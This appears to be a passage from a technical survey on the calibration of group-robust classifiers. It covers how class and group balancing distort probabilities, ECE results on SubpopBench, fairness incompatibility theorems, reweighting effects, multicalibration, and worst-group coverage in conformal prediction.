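The reported probability is above 0.5 exactly when the true probability is above b. Balancing therefore affects predictions the way lowering an ERM network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.095 would. Unlike moving the threshold, it also changes the probabilities.

If training balances the groups instead of the classes, the factor depends on the attribute. CelebA's training set has 3.1 non-blond women for every blond woman and 48 non-blond men for every blond man. If the network can distinguish men from women, a woman with a 10% chance of being blond gets a score of 0.26, but a man with the same chance gets 0.84. Balancing the groups can therefore make calibration much worse for one sex than for the other. GroupDRO's weights change during training and may not end up equal, so these factors are only a guide to its behaviour.

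### Restoring the original base rate

Because the distortion is a known factor, one can divide it out. If q is the reported probability, the corrected one is

p = b·q / (b·q + (1 − b)(1 − q))

This turns 0.514 back into 0.10. The correction doesn't affect AUROC. But if the threshold stays at 0.5, the network will predict death only for patients whose uncorrected probability was above 0.905. On MIMICNotes, where GroupDRO ranks patients no better than ERM, this would undo most of its gain in WGA. On Waterbirds, more of the gain would remain, since the robust methods also improve the ranking there.

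A hospital could show doctors the corrected probability and still flag every patient above 9.5%, which would leave the predictions, WGA and precision unchanged from before the correction. This would also make the threshold an explicit decision about how much worse a missed death is than a false alarm. Flagging patients at a risk of 10% makes sense if missing a death is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but class balancing doesn't guarantee that this ratio is right.

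A network trained on balanced groups needs a separate correction for each attribute value, and applying the right one requires knowing or predicting each new example's attribute. The corrections don't take much data to estimate. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports 182 blond and 8,276 non-blond men in CelebA's validation set, enough to estimate men's base odds of being blond to within about 15%. Estimating men's calibration bin by bin would be much harder, because the 182 blond men would be spread across all the bins.

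The corrected probabilities are right only for populations with the base rate b. Unlike WGA, calibration depends on the mix of groups, so a network calibrated in one hospital will overstate the risk in another where fewer patients die.

### Overconfidence is a separate problem

Networks can also be badly calibrated without any reweighting. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by making its probabilities more extreme, even though its accuracy on new examples doesn't improve. It ends up overconfident, with scores that are too high for likely positives and too low for likely negatives.

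The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the most widely deployed method for calibrating neural networks after training. It divides the network's logits by a single number T, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out data. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by T, so at T = 2 a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25.

Temperature scaling can't repair the damage from class balancing. A score of 0.5 means log-odds of zero, and zero divided by T is still zero. The patient with a true risk of 10% and a score of 0.51 would therefore keep a score above 0.5 at every temperature. Class balancing adds a constant to the log-odds (2.25 on MIMICNotes), while overconfidence multiplies them, so a network with both problems needs two numbers:

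corrected log-odds = (reported log-odds)/T + c

A logistic regression on held-out data can fit T and c together. If the errors differ between attribute groups, though, a single T and c for all groups will leave some errors uncorrected.

Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so WGA, precision and recall stay the same.

Calibration can also matter during training. *MARLA*, the method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), weights training examples by the probability that an ERM network assigns to their true label. Varying the temperature of those probabilities from 0.5 to 4 changed WGA on a dataset of hospital records by at most 3.2 points from the unscaled result, which is small given that WGA at some settings varied by several points between runs.

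(Research on prediction sets uses "calibration" in another sense. Octadion and colleagues mean by it the choice of a threshold for which labels to include in a set, and they distinguish this from the calibration that ECE measures.)

### What SubpopBench shows

Yang and colleagues report overall ECE for every method, but not ECE by attribute group. The table shows overall ECE for the same seven datasets as the earlier precision comparison. The last column is an estimate of the ECE that class balancing alone would produce.

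| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | Estimate for class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 6.3% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 3.4% | 4.7% | 7.0% | 7% |
| Waterbirds | 12.9% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 9% |
| CivilComments | 8.1% | 12.2% | 16.6% | 18% |
| CelebA | 3.3% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8% |
| CheXpert | 8.6% | 21.1% | 39.5% | 24% |
| MIMICNotes | 2.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% | 26% |

The estimate works as follows. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on balanced classes, and let m be its mean score for negatives. Its mean score over the balanced data must be one half, so its mean score for positives is 1 − m. On the real data, its mean score is b(1 − m) + (1 − b)m. Since balancing raises every score when positives are rare, the errors can't cancel, and the positive-class ECE is the mean score minus the base rate:

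ECE = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)m − b = m(1 − 2b)

The benchmark's tables don't include m, but we can calculate it from GroupDRO's AUROC if we assume that the log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. On MIMICNotes this gives m = 0.32, and 0.32 × 0.81 is about 0.26.

For GroupDRO, the estimate is within about four points of the reported value on every dataset except CivilComments, where it is almost six points too high. Class balancing is therefore enough to account for most of GroupDRO's miscalibration on CelebA, CheXpert and MIMICNotes. Results for SqrtReWeight, which gives rare classes less extra weight than full reweighting does, support this explanation, since its ECE is between those of ERM and full reweighting on all three datasets (5.8%, 18.8% and 4.2%).

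DFR's ECE of 39.5% on CheXpert is too high for this explanation. The retrained layer may have given nearly every patient a score close to 0.5, perhaps because of strong regularization. With a base rate of about 10%, that would produce a positive-class ECE of about 40%. DFR's AUROC on CheXpert is 85.5%, slightly higher than ERM's, so its scores still rank patients well, and a correction after training could probably make them usable.

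The same pattern suggests that the benchmark computes positive-class ECE, although its appendix describes the confidence version. On MIMICNotes, DFR's accuracy varies by 19.8 points between runs, but its ECE varies by only 0.3. If the scores were close to 0.5, positive-class ECE would stay around 40% whichever side of 0.5 they fell on, while confidence ECE would change with accuracy.

### Why robust training helps on Waterbirds

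On Waterbirds, DFR lowers ECE from 12.9% to 7.1%, and GroupDRO also lowers it. Even an ERM network perfectly calibrated on the training data would be miscalibrated on the test data, where the background no longer helps predict the bird.

The formula for the odds shows how wrong. In training, there are 62 landbirds for every waterbird on land, but 5.7 waterbirds for every landbird on water. In the test set there are 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird on both. If a network made full use of the background, its odds for "waterbird" on the test set would be off by these factors:

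| Background | Calibrated on the training mix | Calibrated on equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 18 times too low | 3.5 times too high |
| Water | 20 times too high | 3.5 times too high |

A bird that is equally likely to be a waterbird or a landbird would get a score of 0.05 on land and 0.95 on water from the ERM network, but 0.78 on both from the group-balanced one. Balancing the groups still overstates the share of waterbirds, but that error is much smaller than the one it removes. ERM's errors also go in opposite directions on the two backgrounds, so overall ECE may understate how badly calibrated it is here.

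This result wouldn't hold for a population with the same mix of groups as the training set. ERM's probabilities would be about right there, and the balanced network's would be too high on land and too low on water.

### The direction of the trade-off

Yang and colleagues write that ECE has a clear negative correlation with WGA, and call this a fundamental trade-off. But lower ECE normally means better calibration, so a negative correlation would mean that methods with higher WGA are better calibrated, which is not a trade-off. Their description would make sense if the ECE axis in their plot were reversed, so that higher values meant better calibration.

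Their detailed tables allow a direct check. Each correlation in the middle column covers all 19 methods trained with attribute labels. A few methods strongly affect the results, so the last column leaves out LDAM, which trains with a margin around rare classes and has an ECE of at least 28% on the first three datasets. For each of those datasets, it also leaves out one method that failed to train properly (LfF on CelebA and CheXpert, DFR on MIMICNotes).

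| Dataset | Correlation of WGA with ECE, all methods | Without the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | −0.08 | +0.82 |
| CheXpert | −0.26 | +0.49 |
| MIMICNotes | +0.26 | +0.84 |
| Waterbirds | −0.67 | −0.65 |

Among methods that train properly, higher WGA therefore goes with *worse* calibration on CelebA, CheXpert and MIMICNotes, and with better calibration on Waterbirds. As Yang and colleagues conclude, there is a trade-off on the first three datasets, but the correlation between WGA and calibration error is positive there. The trade-off also depends on leaving out the outliers, and it isn't fundamental, since a correction after training could remove much of the calibration error without changing any predictions.

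### Predictions about hospital patients

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured calibration separately for groups of patients defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The study used three databases of hospital records, the largest covering 212,140 patients at Stanford. Its five tasks were predicting death in hospital in each database (three tasks), a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

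They compared a baseline of ERM on all patients together with training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from each group, selecting the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the approach behind GroupDRO. To avoid the problems of binning, they fitted a smooth curve of observed risk against predicted risk and averaged the distance between the two risks, which they call the absolute calibration error.

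When predicting deaths at Stanford, the baseline had a calibration error of 0.27 percentage points overall. The error was more than twice as large for three groups:

| Patients | Death rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.69% | 0.63 points |
| Aged 75 to 89 | 4.08% | 0.68 points |
| Black patients | 1.99% | 0.65 points |

The three errors are almost equal, but they matter more for the youngest patients, for whom the typical error is nearly as large as the risk itself. For the oldest, it is about a sixth of the risk. Judging by log loss would again identify different groups as the worst. Log loss mostly followed the death rate, so it was generally highest for the oldest patients, and the order of the groups had little to do with how well the model ranked patients or was calibrated within each group.

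Robust training rarely helped. When patients were grouped by age, DRO reduced the calibration error for the oldest patients by 0.37 points but worsened calibration and log loss for younger patients. Simpler methods helped in a few cases. Drawing equally from each racial group reduced the calibration error for Black patients by 0.35 points, and training separate models reduced the calibration error for patients aged 18 to 29 and 30 to 44 by about 0.3 points. Selecting models by their worst-group AUROC increased the overall calibration error. On most of the other tasks, the baseline performed best overall, for the worst group, and for each group.

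These changes are all much smaller than the 20-point increase in ECE on MIMICNotes. One likely reason is that Pfohl and colleagues defined groups by attribute alone, so each group contained both patients who died and patients who survived. Giving all older patients more weight doesn't change the odds of death at a given age, and the models' inputs included age, sex and, in the Stanford data, race. SubpopBench defines groups by both attribute and label, so giving more weight to a group of patients who died makes death look more common. The two studies also differ in other ways, including their models and calibration metrics, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

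Small groups also limited what Pfohl and colleagues could detect. The 95% interval for the improvement among Black patients runs from 0.05 to 0.89 points, so equal sampling may have removed most of the calibration error for these patients or hardly any. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data or more informative measurements on such groups when the standard method isn't good enough for them.

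## Can one classifier have equal recall, equal precision and good calibration in every group?

A classifier can have equal recall, equal precision and perfect calibration in attribute groups with different base rates, but only if its false positive rate is lower where positives are rarer. If recall and false positive rate are both equal across these groups, precision must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives. This matters for group-robust classifiers because attribute groups have different base rates when the label is correlated with the attribute.

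### Equal error rates and unequal precision

Suppose two hospitals use the same classifier to detect a disease. Half of the patients at the specialist hospital have the disease, and a tenth of those at the general hospital do. At both hospitals, the classifier has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Per 1,000 patients, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly at the specialist hospital, and 90 correctly and 90 wrongly at the general hospital.

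| | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist hospital | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| General hospital | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| General hospital, if precision were equal | 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 90% |

The last row is possible, but the classifier would have to separate ill from healthy patients much better at the general hospital than at the specialist one.

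On CelebA, the group accuracies estimated earlier for GroupDRO imply that about 69% of the women it labels blond are blond, but only about 24% of the men. Its worst-attribute precision is therefore about 24%, far below the worst-class precision of 61.5% that Yang and colleagues report. Precision is lower for men because fewer of them are blond, not because the network is worse at recognizing blond hair on men. If 20% of the men were blond, as 20% of the women are, the same error rates would give a precision of about 77% for men, higher than for women.

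### The incompatibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the precision formula to show what equal precision requires:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, as long as recall is above zero and precision is below 100%.

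Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. The tool's defenders replied that its precision was about the same for both groups. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal recall, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be (0.51/0.49)/(0.39/0.61), or about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. So both sides' figures could be correct, even though they disagreed about which ones measure fairness.

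Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no decision threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Positives have the same average score in each group.
- Negatives have the same average score in each group.

A classifier can have equal recall, equal precision and good calibration in every group only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features determine every label. This applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. Scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

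The reason is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If positives average x and negatives average y, then b·x + (1 − b)·y = b, which gives

y = b/(1 − b) × (1 − x)

If positives average a score of 0.8 at both hospitals, negatives must average 0.20 at the specialist hospital but 0.02 at the general one. Both averages can match across the hospitals only when positives average 1 and negatives average 0, which is perfect prediction.

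Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked what happens if we keep calibration and drop one of the other two conditions. They assume that nobody can improve the calibrated classifier for either group. Equalizing one kind of error then means making predictions worse for the group with less of it. Their method replaces the scores of a random share α of that group with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration:

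α = (error in the worse group − error in the better group) / (error from giving everyone in the better group its base rate − error in the better group)

No solution exists if α would have to exceed 1. They also proved that calibration and two different equal-error conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect.

In the paper's experiments on income data, equalizing the false negative rates of men and women (measured by average scores) widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, equalizing a weighted mix of both errors between age groups did little harm because the mix was already nearly equal. On COMPAS data, equalizing false positive rates was impossible because even giving every white defendant the same base-rate score would not have raised their false positive rate enough.

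### Calibrated scores can still give equal recall

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that calibrated scores can give equal recall and equal false positive rates at a shared threshold even when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because their conditions concern average scores, whereas recall depends only on which scores are above the threshold.

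The two hospitals provide an example. Replace the classifier's predictions with these scores:

| | Score if flagged | Score if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hospital | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| General hospital | 0.50 | 0.012 |

At both hospitals, each score equals the share of patients with that score who are ill, so calibration is perfect. A shared threshold of 0.4 gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% at both. But ill patients have an average score of 0.82 at the specialist hospital and 0.45 at the general one, so Kleinberg and colleagues' second condition fails.

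Reich and Vijaykumar show when calibrated scores can give equal error rates across groups at a shared threshold t. Such scores exist exactly when some classifier with equal error rates has, in every group, a precision of at least t and more than 1 − t of its negative predictions correct. The hospital classifier would fail at t = 0.6 because its precision at the general hospital is 50%. More informative inputs make the requirement easier to meet. On COMPAS data, their method removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated, but precision still had to differ between groups.

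Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision either. If every flagged patient had a score of 0.9 in one hospital and 0.6 in another, the scores could be perfectly calibrated in both, with precision of 90% in the first and 60% in the second.

### Reading worst-group metrics

These theorems concern equality between groups. A worst-group metric measures the minimum across groups, which can rise while the groups stay unequal. If the hospital classifier improved to a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, its WGA would rise from 90% to 95% and its worst-attribute precision from 50% to 68%. Precision would still be unequal, because it would be 95% at the specialist hospital. The theorems therefore don't imply that a method with a high WGA must have poor worst-attribute precision.

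Worst-group metrics also don't improve when a classifier gets worse on the better group. Pleiss and colleagues' method can close a gap between groups this way, by withholding information, but that can't raise the lowest score. A table that lists only gaps could therefore make a harmful change look like progress.

When precision differs between attribute groups, base rates should be the first thing to check, for example by recomputing each group's precision at a common base rate, as with the men in CelebA. If the gap disappears, the classifier's error rates aren't the cause. The original precision still matters in practice, because a man whom GroupDRO labels blond is probably not blond.

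### Which population the metrics describe

The conflict over precision disappears on a test set where the attribute groups have equal base rates. Waterbirds is one, since waterbirds are 22% of the test images on both backgrounds. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on each background would have these precisions for waterbirds:

| Mix of groups | Precision on land | Precision on water | Overall precision |
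|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Training set | 13% | 98% | 73% |

Both rows show the same classifier, with a WGA of 90%. In the training mix, only 1.6% of birds on land are waterbirds, so most "waterbird" predictions on land are wrong. Equal precision on the standard test set is therefore not evidence of equal precision in a population that keeps the correlation.

Overall precision hardly changes because the overall share of waterbirds is almost the same in the two mixes. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves a related result about average loss. It assumes that the label and the attribute together produce the input, as a disease and a patient's sex both affect an X-ray, and that only the correlation between label and attribute changes while the overall base rate stays fixed. If a classifier's scores have the same distribution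 in every attribute group among examples with the same label, its average loss is the same at every strength of the correlation.

To test this, they trained networks to detect pneumonia in CheXpert X-rays, selecting patients so that 90% of those with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men. An ordinary network had the highest AUROC on test patients with the same mix, but its AUROC fell quickly as the mix changed. They also reweighted the population so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, and trained a network to ignore sex in that population. This network had a lower AUROC than the ordinary one on the original mix, but a higher AUROC on the mixes least like it. Which network is better therefore depends on the population it is expected to be used on, and the same is true when networks are compared by precision.

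Making the base rates equal can also hide a real difference. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

### What reweighting does to the group with more positives

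Equal base rates can also be imposed in training. The weights that Makar and D'Amour used do this, giving each example with label y and attribute a the weight

P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a)

These weights leave the overall share of positives unchanged, unlike weights that make all groups equal in size. They reduce the weight of positives in attribute groups where positives are common and increase it where they are rare.

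Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, used simulated data to find out which groups reweighting harms. They tested six conditions, in which group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group B's base rate was always about 10%. For each condition, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people and trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, with and without the weights.

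Whenever the base rates differed, the group with the higher base rate lost positive predictions and the other group gained them. The loss was largest when the group with more positives was a minority. The table shows the results for logistic regression in that condition. The precision row is calculated from the study's average rates because the study doesn't report precision.

| | Group A: minority, 13.5% positive | Group B: majority, 10% positive |
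|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive | 12.6% → 11.1% | 8.5% → 9.0% |
| Recall | 69% → 63% | 59% → 61% |
| Precision (derived) | 74% → 77% | 69% → 68% |

The gap in recall shrank from 10 points to 2, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from lower recall in group A, an extra 82 missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in precision grew from about 5 points to 9. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with every classifier, so it would not have revealed these changes.

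A minority loses more because the weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall base rate, and the majority largely determines that rate. For a logistic regression that includes the attribute, the log-odds shift by

log[b/(1 − b)] − log[b(a)/(1 − b(a))]

where b is the overall base rate and b(a) is the group's own. The shift was −0.26 when the group with more positives was a minority and −0.07 when it was the majority. The other classifiers mostly followed the same pattern, with recall in the minority falling by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree had almost no gap in recall to begin with in this condition, and reweighting created one of 4.3 points.

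The simulation assumes correct labels, a threshold of 0.5 and features unrelated to the attribute. Ionescu and colleagues point out that real labels may undercount a group's cases, for example if doctors screen its members less often. The group's base rate then seems lower than it is, and reweighting may correct some of the error.

Reweighting also moved the groups' shares of positive predictions closer together, but there is a limit to pursuing that goal along with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about the group from a classifier's features, both overall and within each class, leaves those features unable to predict the label.

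### Calibration in several environments

Although calibration within groups can conflict with equal error rates, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that it can also help to prevent reliance on spurious features. They consider data from several environments, such as hospitals. If patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the score probably depends on a feature whose link to the disease varies between hospitals.

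Suppose two collections of bird photographs each contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but the background matches the bird in 95% of one collection and 70% of the other. A classifier that uses only the background must give every photograph with water the same score. The correct score is 0.95 in the first collection and 0.70 in the second, so the classifier can't be calibrated in both.

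Their main theorem for classification makes this precise under strong conditions:

- The classifier is linear, and the features follow a normal distribution within each class.
- The share of positives is the same in every environment.
- The number of training environments is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the environments differ enough from one another.
- Calibration is exact, as if the data were unlimited.

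A classifier calibrated in every training environment then gives the spurious features zero weight and stays calibrated in new environments of the same kind, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful.

The condition on the share of positives explains why this doesn't contradict the incompatibility results. It also means backgrounds can't simply replace environments. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% on land. A network calibrated on each background in that mix has to use the background, unless the bird alone is always enough to determine the class. Calibration across collections discourages this reliance on the background.

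Wald and colleagues tested three ways to improve calibration across environments on datasets from WILDS. Naive calibration uses pooled data to adjust the scores after training. Robust calibration instead minimizes the worst environment's error. CLOvE fine-tunes the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. The table shows their results for ERM networks.

| Dataset and metric | ERM | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
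|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection), accuracy in a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, worst-case accuracy | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

(The caption for CivilComments says "average group accuracy", but the text describes worst-case performance, and ERM's 63.7% matches the WGA in SubpopBench.)

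FMoW gives the best support for the theory, since the methods that use environments helped there, while naive calibration barely did. On CivilComments, naive calibration achieved 80% of CLOvE's gain without using environments. Naive calibration preserves the order of the scores, so with two classes it can do little more than move the threshold. Wald and colleagues regard their theorems as motivation for the methods rather than a full justification, and expect the methods to fail in some cases.

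### Multicalibration and changes in the population

Multicalibration replaces a list of environments with a set of functions h that pick out or reweight parts of the population. For an outcome Y and a score f(X), it requires

E[(Y − f(X)) × h(X) | f(X)] = 0 for every h in the set

If h is 1 for women and 0 for men, this is calibration among women. If h is the density ratio, which is how much more common each kind of input is in a new population, it is calibration in that population. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues (2022), based on this idea, that a multicalibrated predictor estimates average outcomes well in a population it has never seen, provided that the density ratio is in the set and the same input has the same chance of being positive in both populations. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend these guarantees and find that they depend on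 how well the available functions can represent the density ratio.

The assumption about equal chances usually fails when a spurious correlation changes. For example, a blurry bird on water is more likely to be a waterbird in the Waterbirds training mix than in the test mix. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows h to depend on the label as well. If the set contains the density ratio of every target population, and the predictor's calibration error is at most α for each, then rescaling its scores could lower its mean squared error by at most 2√α in any target population. A predictor with poor features could meet this bound and still be inaccurate.

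The set also cannot include every possible mix of groups, because one mix contains only waterbirds, and a score of 0.8 is always too low there. Wu and colleagues note the same problem when h is the label itself, a requirement that only a perfect predictor could meet. The requirement can be met if the overall share of waterbirds is fixed and only their backgrounds change. Under Makar and D'Amour's assumptions, a network that used only the bird could have equal recall on both backgrounds and be calibrated overall in every such mix. It would be calibrated on each background separately only if the two backgrounds had equal base rates.

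Wu and colleagues tested their method on predicting numbers rather than classes, so their experiments don't test any of this on group-robust classifiers. With settings chosen on data like the training data, their method reduced the typical error in predicting incomes for new occupations from ERM's 0.487 to 0.428. In predicting poverty from satellite images of new countries, the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predictions and outcomes rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.07.

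## Are prediction sets and abstentions reliable for the worst group?

Calibration matters because systems use a classifier's confidence to build prediction sets and to decide when to abstain. By default, neither is reliable for the worst group. A prediction set should contain the true label at a stated rate, but in one experiment the sets contained it for 89% of all images and only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group fixes most of this gap without retraining. Abstention, where the system declines to answer if the classifier is unsure, is harder to fix because it can lower accuracy in a group where the classifier is usually wrong.

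### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a method for building sets of labels with a guaranteed coverage, which is the rate at which the sets contain the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training, called the calibration set.
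2. Give each one a score that is high when the classifier is badly wrong, such as one minus the probability it gives to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × the target coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new example, compute the score that each possible label would have, and return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and the target is 80%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is 0.60, so a set contains every label with a probability of at least 40%. If the classifier gives a new image a 90% chance of being a waterbird, the set is just "waterbird". If it gives 55%, the set contains both labels, which is sure to be right but no use to anyone. (A set can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.30, a label would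 need a probability of 70%, and the second image would get no label at all.)

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same population as the other nine, its score for the true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true label. This is true even if the classifier is inaccurate or has a high ECE, although a bad classifier produces larger sets.

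But the argument only works for an image drawn at random from the whole population. Waterbirds on land tend to have high scores, so they are more likely than other images to be above the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the sets always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, yet overall coverage is 90%, as promised. To detect this, they recommend computing coverage in each group and reporting the lowest value, the worst-group coverage.

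### One threshold or one for each group

Octadion and colleagues tested whether group-robust training improves worst-group coverage. They took image features for Waterbirds and CelebA from four backbone networks: a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on each dataset, CLIP (trained on images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled ImageNet. On each backbone's fixed features, they trained a last layer using ERM, DFR, balanced subsampling, a last-layer version of GroupDRO, or AFR, which gives more weight to examples that an ERM model gets wrong. The target was 90% coverage. Their main score adds up the probabilities of the labels from the most likely down to the true one.

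They then compared a single threshold for all groups with a separate one for each group. A group is defined partly by the label, which is unknown for a new image, so with separate thresholds, each label has to be tested against the threshold of the group the image would belong to if that label were right. For a bird on land, "waterbird" has to meet the threshold for waterbirds on land, and "landbird" the one for landbirds on land, so only the background has to be known.

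The table shows worst-group coverage for ERM, and how far apart the best and worst training methods were.

| Dataset and backbone | ERM, shared threshold | ERM, separate thresholds | Range across methods, shared | Range across methods, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 | 2.4 |
| Waterbirds, DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
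| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 | 0.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 88.0% | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 82.2% | 88.6% | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, DINOv2 | 81.3% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 88.6% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The training method hardly affects coverage when each group has its own threshold. As Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, this is largely true by construction, because the rank argument applies within each group. The experiments add a measurement of how large the failure is under a shared threshold.

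The title *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* is a little too strong, because with a shared threshold the training method matters a great deal on three of the four Waterbirds backbones. On CLIP features, DFR with a shared threshold had a worst-group coverage of 85.0%, almost the same as ERM with separate thresholds. Robust training and separate thresholds can therefore give similar results here, although changing the thresholds takes much less compute and worked on every backbone.

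Retraining the whole network gave similar results. On Waterbirds, training a ResNet-50 with GroupDRO instead of ERM raised WGA from 51.6% to 73.8% and worst-group coverage under a shared threshold from 56.8% to 73.3%. Giving the ERM network separate thresholds raised its worst-group coverage to 86.5% but did not change its WGA.

WGA is a reasonable guide to coverage when all groups share a threshold. In seven of the eight combinations of dataset and backbone, the method with the highest WGA had a coverage shortfall not significantly larger than the smallest. When each group has its own threshold, coverage no longer separates the methods, so set size is more useful to compare.

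### Why the shortfall can be so large

Under a shared threshold, overall coverage is fixed at about the target, so any shortfall in one group has to be balanced by the others. If π is the worst group's share of the calibration data, then

target − worst-group coverage = (1 − π) × (coverage of all other groups − worst-group coverage) ≤ (1 − π) × D

Here D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the worst group's scores and everyone else's. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two populations that score at or below the threshold. If the two populations have the same distribution of scores, D is zero and there is no shortfall.

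The formula also shows why overall coverage is a poor warning sign. In the Waterbirds experiments, waterbirds on land were 2.5% of the calibration data. If their coverage is 51%, the other groups need only 91% coverage to bring the overall figure to 90%.

The shortfall was between 59% and 93% of the bound on Waterbirds, and between 43% and 58% on CelebA. A researcher who has group labels for the calibration set can therefore compute D in advance to roughly estimate how much separate thresholds would help. But measuring each group's coverage directly is just as easy with those labels.

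### Limits of the coverage study

The classifiers were weaker than published ones. With the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, ERM had a WGA of 51.0%, compared with 72.6% in earlier work, and last-layer GroupDRO had 65.4%, compared with 91.4% for GroupDRO on a full network. A stronger classifier would probably have a smaller shortfall. The DINOv2 results support this, since ERM did best on Waterbirds with those features and separate thresholds added only 6.3 points. The 51% under a shared threshold is therefore better read as an example of how badly such a threshold can fail than as a typical value.

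The CelebA results provide little evidence about coverage for blond men where they are rare. Octadion and colleagues resampled both datasets so that the classes were equal in size and the attribute matched the label in 95% of images, but on CelebA they counted "blond and male" as a match, reversing the real correlation. Blond men became 47.5% of the data, and their 7,095 calibration images were repeated draws from only 140 photographs.

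Octadion and colleagues also excluded 33 of their 200 training runs because WGA was below a minimum they had set beforehand. The excluded runs include all the CelebA runs for AFR, and those for ERM with two of the backbones. Excluding them doesn't seem to have strengthened the paper's results. With the excluded methods added back, the range across methods was still at most 2.7 points under separate thresholds, and was larger than before under a shared threshold.

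Even with separate thresholds, worst-group coverage averaged 86% to 88%, below the 90% target. Mean coverage over the groups was 90.2%, and most of the difference arises because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. The smallest Waterbirds groups had only 66 calibration images each. At that size, the standard formula for split conformal prediction gives true coverage a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across calibration sets. Octadion and colleagues had predicted that every method would come within two points of the target, but this happened in only one of the eight combinations.

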